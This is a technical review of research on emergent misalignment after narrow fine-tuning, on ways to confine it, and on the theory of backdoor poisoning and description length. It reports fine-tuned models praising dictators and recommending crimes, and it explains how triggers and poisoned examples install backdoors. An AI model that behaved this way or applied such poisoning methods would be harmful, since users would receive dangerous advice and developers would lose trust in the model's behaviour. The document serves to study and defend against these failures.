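*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and tests a repair. It continues training the inoculated model with the prompt present, using the model's own answers without the prompt as targets. This is close to backdoor dilution, except that the clean answers are added after the original fine-tuning instead of during it.

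## Misconduct in one domain compared with misconduct everywhere

An inoculation prompt can make misconduct depend on an instruction, but misconduct can also depend on a subject, such as medicine or computer code. Misconduct in one subject can naturally be compared with an unconditional policy of misconduct in every subject. A language model fine-tuned on bad conduct in one subject often behaves badly in many others too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48.

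Many later studies use the same eight questions and the same scoring. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, a conditional policy with the subject as its trigger, or to give bad advice about everything, an unconditional policy. Both fit the data equally well, just as a conditional and an unconditional policy both fit a dataset of poisoned examples without clean ones.

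### Training loss and broad alignment

If ordinary training could easily reach the domain-limited policy, some runs should fit the bad advice as well as the others do and still behave well on other subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained adapters for two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4, using insecure code, bad advice on finance, medicine and car maintenance, and chemistry answers written by people. In most combinations of model and dataset, models that fitted the narrow data better gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

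*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* then varied the learning-rate schedule while keeping to one model and the financial advice. The workshop abstract gives the number of schedules as 29. Some lowered the rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others cycled it up and down. The experimenters compared pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score.

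On 24 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, the largest difference between any two of the 29 runs was 14.4 points out of 100. It fell to 9.1 points with 50 questions, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with all 320. On 200 everyday questions it was 4.1. The largest of 406 pairwise differences will mostly reflect noise, which shrinks in this way as a test gets longer. The runs averaged only 34 points for alignment on the everyday questions, so a run that had confined its bad advice to finance should have stood out by tens of points.

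Ordinary training on this data therefore doesn't seem to produce the domain-limited policy, but this doesn't prove that the policy is more complex. Nothing in the data favoured learning a limit, so one might not have formed even if it needed hardly any weights. The schedules also changed only the step size, while the starting weights, data and adapter type stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues allow that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum of the loss. They didn't measure how many parameters or bits either policy needs.

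### What it takes to confine bad advice

Training can produce a domain-limited policy if the experimenter adds something to the loss or the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from one of four domains: insecure code, or bad legal, medical or security advice.

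One safeguard adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = L + λ·KL(θ, θ₀).

Here L is the usual training loss, λ is 0.1, and KL measures how far the next-token probabilities of the model in training, θ, have moved from those of the original model, θ₀. Another method adds a "persona vector", the average difference in activations between evil and helpful answers, to the residual stream during training. This reduces the pressure on the weights to move towards evil. Another uses an inoculation prompt. The last mixes in 5% of harmless conversations, about 270 examples, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did, excluding refusals.

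The table averages the results over the four domains, with one run for each.

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% harmless data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% harmless data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% |

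With the selected data, misconduct nearly vanished outside the domain and stayed as common as before inside it. By this test, learning the condition took at most about 270 clean examples beyond the 5,400 bad ones. The KL penalty also confined the misconduct to the domain, but nearly halved it there. This makes sense, since the penalty was applied to the bad examples themselves and so opposed the behaviour the model was supposed to learn.

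Kaczér and colleagues also measured the safeguards' effect on harmless tasks. On the three harder levels of an invented algebra task in which the operators swap meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% correct, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. The persona vector didn't hurt ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks, but it hurt reinforcement learning on school maths. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a safeguard and fell to 38.3% with the vector at the strength used in the table. With 5% harmless data, it reached 91.3%.

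Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues had less success with added data in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried seven methods that used about 300 examples of good conduct. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't improve the model's answers to general questions. Giving them more weight did, but the model then gave less of the harmful medical advice. Two methods best preserved both good general answers and the harmful medical advice: a KL penalty computed only on the good examples, and preference training on pairs of good and bad answers. Even with these methods, getting more of one meant losing some of the other.

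At least two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 as misaligned, because the original model never scored lower, so they would catch mild misconduct that a threshold of 30 misses. They also used only 221 distinct good examples, and a more varied set worked better.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised specific features inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. If z is a feature's activity in the model during training and z₀ its activity in the original, then a feature that rises with misalignment adds

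λ·max(0, z − z₀)²

to the loss. For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ change places. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the bad direction.

Averaged over six domains, the penalty cut misalignment on general questions by 93%, while bad advice in the trained domain fell by 4.14% relative to its rate without the penalty. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. The loss on the training data rose only modestly, so the model could fit the bad advice almost as well without strengthening the penalized features.

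However, broad misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again, they found new features in layer 20 that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. The data contained no misconduct outside finance, so training didn't directly reward misconduct elsewhere. The new ways the model learned to give bad financial advice must also have affected its answers to other questions.

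In a newer variant of *inoculation prompting*, the developer trains an adapter on the unwanted trait, keeps it attached and frozen during fine-tuning, and then discards it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares this with several other methods in nine set-ups. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed the unwanted one less and left more backdoors.

A model's misconduct can also look confined to one domain when tested with general questions and still occur outside it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system message asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, though the questions were still unrelated to programming. With the same system message and only 20% insecure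 code, it was 22.3%. The model had learned a condition closer to "the prompt looks like the code data" than to "the user wants code". The eight standard questions would have missed this, so the 270 examples may have limited the misconduct less tightly than the table suggests.

### Why training might favour the broad policy

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reason for the spread is still contested. One explanation is that a general policy of misconduct is simpler than a narrow one because it needs no test for the subject. Kaczér and colleagues report that an ICLR 2026 paper attributes the spread to the general policy's smaller weight changes and greater stability. Misalignment tended to return in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs, which fits this explanation. But if 5% of harmless data is enough to overturn the preference for the general policy, that preference can't be very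 strong.

Another explanation is that earlier training had already made a general "bad character" easy to adopt. Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once with a system message describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity between the two runs gave a small set of directions for each of four domains. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

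Removing the shared directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also eliminated the bad advice in the trained domain, so this experiment didn't produce a model that misbehaved only in that domain. Nadaf's directions came from a model that had already learned to be an assistant, so it is unclear whether pretraining created them.

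If this explanation is right, the broad policy is easier to learn only when training starts from that model. A network trained from scratch would have to learn the bad character first, and the domain-limited policy might then be no harder to learn than the broad one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of the prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less evil answers to prompts further from the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure comes from the best layer in each model and from groups of up to 20 prompts, which both make the correlation look stronger, but many other layers gave a similar pattern.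 Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent relation with distance.

Li and colleagues also found that the direction of misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice was nearly unrelated to the one in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. This is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that code shares the common directions, although Nadaf measured them before the harmful training and Li and colleagues measured them after it. If Li and colleagues are right, the "unconditional" policy also depends on the prompt, weakening gradually as prompts become less like the training data. The usual comparison would then be between a narrow condition and a broad, gradual one.

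A third explanation involves the gate, the part of the network that recognises the domain and switches the behaviour on. Suppose a gate misses 2% of medical questions, and the model then gives good advice. If this raises its loss on those training answers by 0.5 per token, the average loss over the whole dataset rises by 0.01. A model with no gate avoids that loss. Switching the behaviour on for gardening questions doesn't raise the loss, because the data contains none. Training would therefore tend to make the gate respond to a wider range of questions, even if a narrow gate took no extra weights. A few harmless examples would counter this, because wrongly switching the behaviour on for them would raise the loss too.

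The measurements don't test this argument directly. Zhang and colleagues come closest, suggesting that models fail to learn when not to generalise unless their training examples are varied and clearly separable. A gate that sometimes fails could explain the modest rise in loss in *BLOCK-EM*, but the penalty could have raised the loss in other ways. In the added-data runs, misconduct in the domain didn't fall, but Kaczér and colleagues tested it on only 30 questions per domain, too few to detect a gate that fails on 2% of questions.

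Some of the broad misconduct may also come from losing earlier safety training. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, training on even the highest-voted chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most down-voted ones. If so, the model has lost some restraint without learning a general policy of misconduct, and comparing the two policies would overstate how readily training produces the general one.

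### Answer length and format

Superficial features of the data can change how far misconduct spreads and how easily it disappears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They tested one model, mostly on financial advice.

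The format of the training data also affects how far misconduct spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as requests for advice, while keeping the content. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tried. Code resembles the everyday questions in the test less than advice does, which may be why misconduct taught through code spreads less.

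Both results complicate the measurements of confinement. Harmless examples may differ from the bad ones in length or format as well as in subject, and a model's misconduct can depend on any of these differences. Unless the examples are matched on everything but subject, an experiment can't show that the condition the model learned so easily was the subject.

### A subject and an arbitrary string

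A language model already represents whether a question is about medicine, and nearly every word of the question is evidence of it. By contrast, an arbitrary trigger string may occur only once in a prompt, and the model has to learn that it matters. A subject also takes fewer bits to specify in a code like the one in the German example, about 7 for one subject out of a hundred compared with about 20 for one string out of a million.

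However, a subject has less definite edges. Questions about diet or sleep are close to medicine, and a model needs examples to learn whether to treat them as medical. Azarbal and colleagues showed the effect of this closeness in a small experiment with Gemma-2-2b-it. The model first learned a rule that assigns a colour to a point and a word, with words from seven categories, including foods, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The experimenters then fine-tuned it on nine positive-emotion words with the colours swapped. Its accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero, although the new data contained no words from them.

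They next added clean examples of a single word from another category, paired with 20 points. For most categories, the model learned the right colours for that word but not for others like it. A single random string, however, restored much of the accuracy on random strings the model hadn't seen. Accuracy on negative emotions was the hardest to recover, even with five words. The number of clean examples needed to teach the model the limits of a condition therefore depended on how similar the cases outside it were.

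An arbitrary string should usually need fewer clean examples by this measure, because little ordinary text resembles it. But a string can also have close neighbours, as with the adapters that responded to almost any RFC number. A string could therefore need more weights or bits than a subject but fewer clean examples. To test this, a study would have to train models to give the same bad advice under both kinds of condition with the same clean data, which none of these studies did.

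## Spare capacity: a theory of when a backdoor fits

Experiments measure what a condition needed under one training recipe, but not whether some general property of a class of models determines if a condition can fit at all. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found such a property for classifiers that choose between two labels. A backdoor fits when the class can label ordinary data correctly and still has room to give arbitrary labels to some inputs that never occur in ordinary data. They call the amount of this room memorization capacity.

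### The learner and the attacker

The learner chooses one classifier from a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers with three weights. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution D, and one member of H, h*, gives every input its true label, +1 or −1. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means it chooses a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

The attacker chooses a patch function, which turns an input x into a triggered version, patch(x). The patch must leave the true label of ordinary inputs unchanged:

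h*(patch(x)) = h*(x).

A patch must not change the input's true label. Adding an invisible pixel to a spam message meets this rule because the message is still spam. Without the rule, an attacker could "patch" a spam message by replacing it with a genuine one, and the label "not spam" would be correct.

The attacker also chooses a target label t. They draw m ordinary inputs whose true label is the opposite of t, patch them, label them t and add them to the training data. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold. First, some classifier in H must fit all the clean and poisoned examples without error. Second, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier the learner picks must give the label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε of patched inputs, however many clean examples the learner has.

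### Capacity and the two theorems

The class H can memorise k non-overlapping sets of inputs on top of h* if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label the sets +1 or −1, some classifier in H gives each set its assigned label and agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The memorization capacity, mcap, is the largest k for which such sets exist. For backdoors, the only sets that count are those the attacker's patches can produce, each consisting of the patched versions of all ordinary inputs with one true label.

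The VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, is the size of the largest group of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Capacity can't exceed it, because taking one input from each memorised set gives such a group.

The two main theorems are:

- If mcap ≥ 1, some patch gives a successful attack.
- If mcap = 0, no patch does.

The first result follows almost directly from the definition. If the capacity is at least 1, some classifier in H agrees with h* on ordinary inputs and labels every patched input t, so the learner finds a classifier with no training errors. With enough examples of each kind, that classifier also does well on new ordinary and patched inputs.

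The second theorem applies when an attack works however small an error rate the attacker demands. If the patched inputs made up 2% of ordinary data, a classifier that mislabelled 99% of them would be wrong on at least 1.98% of ordinary inputs, so its error rate couldn't be made arbitrarily small. The patched inputs must therefore have probability zero in ordinary data. h* gives them their true label and the backdoored classifier gives them t, so the class can label them either way, and its capacity is at least 1.

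This proof rules out only backdoors that don't lower ordinary accuracy. An attack that always lowers it by half a percentage point counts as a failure, though an attacker might be happy with that result.

A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, because the definition covers every assignment of labels to the k sets, including the one the attacker wants. Each backdoor needs its own poisoned examples. The number needed per backdoor grows with k, because the learner has to get all the backdoors right together, but it grows only logarithmically.

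### One unused direction

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, as a neuron does, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Manoj and Blum consider data that lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For example, inputs might have three coordinates (d = 3), and the last is always 0 in ordinary data (s = 2).

Let the true classifier have the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let ordinary inputs have scores between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1. The attacker's trigger sets the third coordinate to 1, and the target label is +1. Changing the third weight from 0 to 10 installs the backdoor:

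| Input | Score without the trigger | Score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 12 |
| (−3, 1, 0) | −1 | 9 |
| (−1, −3, 0) | −3 | 7 |
| (−3, −4, 0) | −5 | 5 |

Without the trigger, the scores are the same as before the change, because the new third weight multiplies zero. Any value above 5 would work. A fainter trigger needs a larger weight. For example, a trigger of 0.1 needs one above 50.

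The unconditional policy, which answers +1 to everything, could be implemented by adding a constant larger than 5 to every score. That constant is also one number, so by this count the condition adds no parameters. The detector already exists, as in the single-bit attacks on image classifiers.

With the first two weights fixed, the same third weight can implement two triggers. Setting the third coordinate to −1 lowers every score by 10 and turns positive inputs negative. But no third weight makes both triggers produce +1, so the attacker can't choose the two labels independently. Memorization capacity counts only sets whose labels can be chosen independently, so more than k backdoors sometimes fit in a capacity of k.

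In a linear classifier, each direction that the ordinary data don't use has its own weight. Manoj and Blum prove that a classifier with d inputs, whose ordinary data occupy s dimensions, has a capacity of at least d − s backdoors. With 1,000 inputs and data that occupy 100 dimensions, it has room for at least 900.

If the data fill a solid region instead of a flat one, the capacity of a linear classifier is zero, because any change in the direction of its weights misclassifies some ordinary inputs. The loss of accuracy can still be tiny. Suppose that in the example the third coordinate varies evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, and the scores vary evenly between −5 and 5. With a third weight of 10, the classifier mislabels about 0.5% of ordinary inputs, and the trigger still works on every input.

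A class can also have spare capacity when ordinary data fill the whole input space. Manoj and Blum's example is a class of rules on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose answer may switch between +1 and −1 up to d times. If the true rule switches s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. A rule that may switch 10 times when the true rule switches twice can relabel any of four chosen points. Each relabelled point takes two switches, one to change the answer and one to change it back.

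### A random trigger

An attacker doesn't have to know which directions the data leave unused, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction lies mostly outside any given small subspace. In a d-dimensional space, the component of a random unit vector inside an s-dimensional subspace has a typical length of √(s/d), which is 0.82 when s = 2 and d = 3, and 0.1 when s = 2 and d = 200.

The trigger must not change the true label, so this component has to be shorter than the margin γ, the distance from the nearest ordinary input to the boundary between the labels. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger of length 1 works with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least of order

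s·log(s/δ)/γ².

For s = 2, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 740, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

### How many poisoned examples

The theorem guarantees success with a number of poisoned examples of order

m = (1/ε)(VC(H) + log(1/δ)).

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in it, and the worked example shows why. Suppose the clean data have fixed the first two weights, and the learner picks the smallest third weight that fits the poisoned examples. If the lowest-scoring poisoned example scored −4 before the attacker patched it, the third weight is just above 4, and the trigger works on every input that scores above −4. It fails only on inputs that score lower than all m poisoned ones did before patching, which on average are 1/(m + 1) of the negative inputs. Nineteen poisoned examples give an average failure rate of 5%. More clean examples don't change this,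 because their third coordinate is always 0.

The poisoned share of the data can therefore be as small as the attacker likes, which resembles the near-constant poison count in language models. But the formula doesn't explain that result. It includes the VC dimension, which is enormous for a large network, so the required number of poisoned examples would grow with the model. Even in the worked example, the formula overestimates the number needed. With ε and δ both at 0.05, it gives 120 examples for d = 3 and about 200,000 for d = 10,000, before the unspecified constant. In both cases, 59 would be enough. The trigger fails on more than 5% of negative inputs only if every poisoned example misses the lowest-scoring 5%, and with 59 examples the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

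In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) criticise the bound for this reason and prove that one poisoned example can be enough. Their attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training. In the worked example, the attacker could add the single point (0, 0, 2) with the label +1. If training keeps the weights small while giving this point a score of 1, it sets the third weight to 0.5. A test-time trigger five times as long, with a third coordinate of 10, then adds 5 to every score, just enough to bring the lowest-scoring ordinary inputs up to the boundary.

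When the direction is unused, the poisoned example only has to be longer than 1/√C, where C sets how heavily the learner weighs errors against large weights. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned and clean linear models then agree on all ordinary inputs. If ordinary data vary along the trigger's direction, the required length r depends on the number of clean examples n:

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

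Here R is the greatest length of an ordinary input, and τ limits how closely any ordinary input lines up with the trigger. For n = 10,000, τ = 0.05, R = 5 and C = 1, r has to exceed about 2,500. Doubling the clean data doubles this minimum, so one poisoned example is still enough, but it has to be longer. This is a worst case, and much shorter examples worked in experiments. On CIFAR-10 the poisoned example was no longer than the longest ordinary picture, though the test-time trigger was about four times that length.

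### A learner with limited weights

Spare directions help the attacker only if the learner can use them. Manoj and Blum show this with a learner that must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the side of its label, using a weight vector of length at most 1/γ. If every trigger has length at most the margin γ, and there are enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within this limit fits all of them.

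In the worked example, γ is 1, assuming no other direction separates the labels more widely. The weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a length of 1, the most the limit allows. An input that must score −1 or less without the trigger has to score at least 1 with it, so a trigger of length 1 has to add at least 2. That requires a third weight of 2 or more, which exceeds the limit. The learner is left with some training errors, which can be a sign to a developer that something is wrong with the data.

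The protection depends on a tight limit and short triggers. If the length limit were 1.1 instead of 1, the third weight could reach about 0.46, and a trigger of about 13 would work on every input.

### Deep networks

Deep networks probably have spare capacity, since a hand-built detector one channel wide fits into a trained image classifier with little loss of accuracy. The part of the theory about learning applies less well to deep networks. It uses VC arguments to show that a classifier with no training errors also does well on new inputs, and Manoj and Blum note, in discussing how to detect backdoors, that such arguments don't explain how neural networks generalise.

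The theory also covers only triggers that never occur in ordinary data. A rare string nearly meets this condition, but a subject such as medicine doesn't, because ordinary users ask medical questions. A model that gives bad medical advice therefore makes errors on ordinary inputs, so we can't use the theory to estimate the cost of confining misconduct to one subject.

Peinemann and colleagues extend their result to networks with several layers, but the proof assumes very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse how a language model's quality on clean text falls as the poisoned share of its pretraining data grows, but they don't study triggered behaviour.

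*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) connects capacity to detection instead. An attacker alters a function so that its answer changes on a randomly chosen trigger input, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power sees one function and one input, and must decide whether they are the altered function and its trigger. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the function class. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a trigger that affects one input in a billion is almost always detectable, while one that affects one input in a thousand may not be. In a less flexible class, the original answer is easier to predict from the answers on other inputs, so a changed answer is easier to detect.

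### Which solution training prefers

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) objects that capacity doesn't show how effective a given backdoor is. It proves bounds on the poisoned model's errors that depend on the share of poisoned data, the trigger's direction and length, and the distribution of clean data. When clean data lie in a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily small, which matches the example of a 0.1 trigger with a weight above 50.

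Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, go further and work out which linear classifier a learner with a penalty on large weights ends up with. They keep the test-time trigger fixed and vary the trigger's strength in training, α. For a squared-error loss, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction is approximately

Aα/(B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the penalty and the poisoned share (this C is unrelated to Peinemann and colleagues'). The weight is small when α is small, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines.

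The worked example shows why. If the poisoned examples have a third coordinate of 12, a third weight of 0.5 gives all of them a score of at least 1. A test-time trigger of 1 then adds only 0.5 to the score, too little to change any label. If the training trigger is also 1, the third weight must be 6, and the same test-time trigger works on every input. With a training trigger of 0.1, the weight would have to be 60, and the penalty on a weight that large may outweigh the loss from misclassifying the poisoned examples.

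Flynn and colleagues also prove for this loss that the most effective trigger direction is the one along which ordinary data vary least, with an unused direction as the extreme case. They saw the same peak and the same advantage for low-variance directions in ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. Their proofs cover only linear models.

Manoj and Blum's theory distinguishes only between classifiers that fit the training data and classifiers that don't, so it doesn't include this preference for small weights. If the training data in the worked example contains no poisoned examples, a third weight of 0 fits as well as one of 10 or 1,000. A learner that penalizes large weights would set the weight to 0. Gradient descent without a penalty would leave it at its starting value, because every ordinary input multiplies it by zero. A classifier with 900 unused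 directions has room for 900 backdoors, but that is no reason to expect ordinary training to create one.

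## Counting the cost in bits: local volume and the learning coefficient

Memorization capacity shows whether a condition can fit into a class of models, but not how precisely the weights must be set. A backdoor may work for almost any value of an unused weight, or for only one value in a million. Description length reflects this difference, because a weight that must be set precisely takes more bits to specify. Two measures estimate this precision by testing how far a trained network's weights can move before its behaviour or its loss changes.

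### The chance of drawing a network at random

Suppose someone draws a network's weights at random from the distribution that developers use to set them before training. The local volume of a trained network is the probability that this draw produces a network with almost the same behaviour. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, makes "almost the same" precise with the KL divergence. For one input, this is the average of

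log(trained network's probability / other network's probability)

over the possible outputs, weighted by the trained network's probabilities. It is zero when the two networks agree exactly. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The neighbourhood of a trained network contains every setting of the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained one without the divergence, averaged over a set of test inputs, rising to a cutoff ε. The local volume is the probability of this neighbourhood under the initial distribution, and

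description length = −log₂(local volume).

A neighbourhood with a probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore has a description length of 10 bits.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, with a cutoff of 0.01 nats. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 for each of the model's 31 million weights. An ordinary file stores a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so 1.2 billion bits is not the shortest description of the network. One possible reason is that the initial distribution gives very little probability to weights that training has moved a long way. Another is that the estimated number of bits is too high.

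### Why the estimate overstates the bits

The basic estimator picks a random direction in the space of all weights and moves the network that way until the average divergence reaches the cutoff. If the distance moved is r and the network has n weights, the neighbourhood would have a volume proportional to rⁿ if it were a ball. The estimator averages rⁿ over many directions. (The full version also weights each point by its initial probability, because some directions never change the behaviour and would otherwise have infinite length.)

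This average is correct in the long run, but a practical number of samples almost always gives far too small a volume. For example, a neighbourhood might be shaped like a stretched ball in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, 0.1. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit its distance to the boundary to about 0.014. This is 7.07 times too small, and since volume scales with the radius to the power of a million, the estimated volume is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The directions that would correct the average are so rare that nobody would ever sample one.

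Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often along directions in which the behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from statistics that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. The probability that the corrected estimator overstates the volume by m orders of magnitude is still at most one in 10ᵐ. A larger estimate is therefore almost certainly a better one, and the bits calculated from it are an upper limit.

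Upper limits are of little help in measuring how many bits a condition adds, because that requires subtracting one network's bit count from another's. If one estimate is 30,000 bits too high and the other 50,000, the difference is wrong by 20,000 bits.

### Pictures the network learned to get wrong

Scherlis and Belrose estimated local volume in a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M. In the two larger models, local volume generally fell during training, as expected if the networks were acquiring information.

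They also compared two ConvNeXt networks trained on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of pictures of the same kind. They call the second network poisoned, but it has no trigger. It still had to classify its training pictures correctly, and it did worse than the normal network on new pictures.

The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, so it needed more bits. This was true whether the experimenters measured the divergence on 1,024 test pictures, none from the set that the network had learned to get wrong, or on training pictures, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 updates, when its errors on the separate set began to diverge from those on the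 validation set.

This is some evidence that local volume can reveal extra complexity on inputs where two networks behave alike. But nothing visible distinguished the pictures that the network had to get wrong, so it presumably had to memorise many of them individually. A backdoor trigger such as a white square in the corner is a much simpler condition. The poisoned network also performed worse on ordinary pictures, whereas a well-made backdoor barely affects performance on them, so the smaller volume may reflect poor generalisation rather than the hidden behaviour.

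### The learning coefficient

The other measure describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let V(c) be the volume of the weights around a trained network whose loss is within c of the minimum. When c is small,

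V(c) ~ c^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance c form a disc with area πc, so λ is 1. With a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, either weight can move a long way while the other is near zero, and λ is only 1/4. Halving a small tolerance takes λ extra bits, one bit in the first case and a quarter of a bit in the second. A network with n weights has λ = n/2 if its loss is quadratic in every direction. Redundancy among the weights makes λ smaller.

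Local volume and the learning coefficient can rank the complexity of two networks differently. For example, losses of w² and (10w)² both have λ = 1/2, but at every tolerance the second allows the weight only a tenth of the range, so specifying the weight takes 3.3 more bits, which only local volume counts.

Pythia's local volume shrank roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, as it would for a simple bowl. If that holds generally, this method gives any two networks of the same size the same exponent, and the extra bits a condition needs come entirely from the constant that the learning coefficient λ omits. Estimates of λ are normally well below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they used KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because the initial distribution cuts off directions that never change the behaviour.

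Lau and colleagues estimate λ by repeatedly adding random noise to the trained weights while the gradient pulls them back towards low loss. They multiply the average rise in loss by N/log N, where N is the number of training examples. For a million examples and an average rise of 0.01, the estimate is about 720. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, so training settings affect the complexity of the trained network.

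Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the method on linear networks, for which theory gives the true value. The estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million weights. The true value was not known for ordinary deep networks, so the estimates could not be checked against it there.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, instead compared the estimate with how far a model can be compressed. They rounded the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). They caution that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values. A tolerance of 0.5 nats is also very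 loose for measuring backdoors, since losing a rarely used backdoor entirely could raise the loss by much less than that.

### Clean, conditional and unconditional networks

Let B be a network's description length on a given set of test inputs. The cost of a condition is then

B(conditional) − B(unconditional),

where the two networks have the same architecture, initial distribution and cutoff, and show the behaviour equally strongly when triggered. Subtracting B(clean) from each gives the cost of the whole backdoor and the cost of the behaviour alone.

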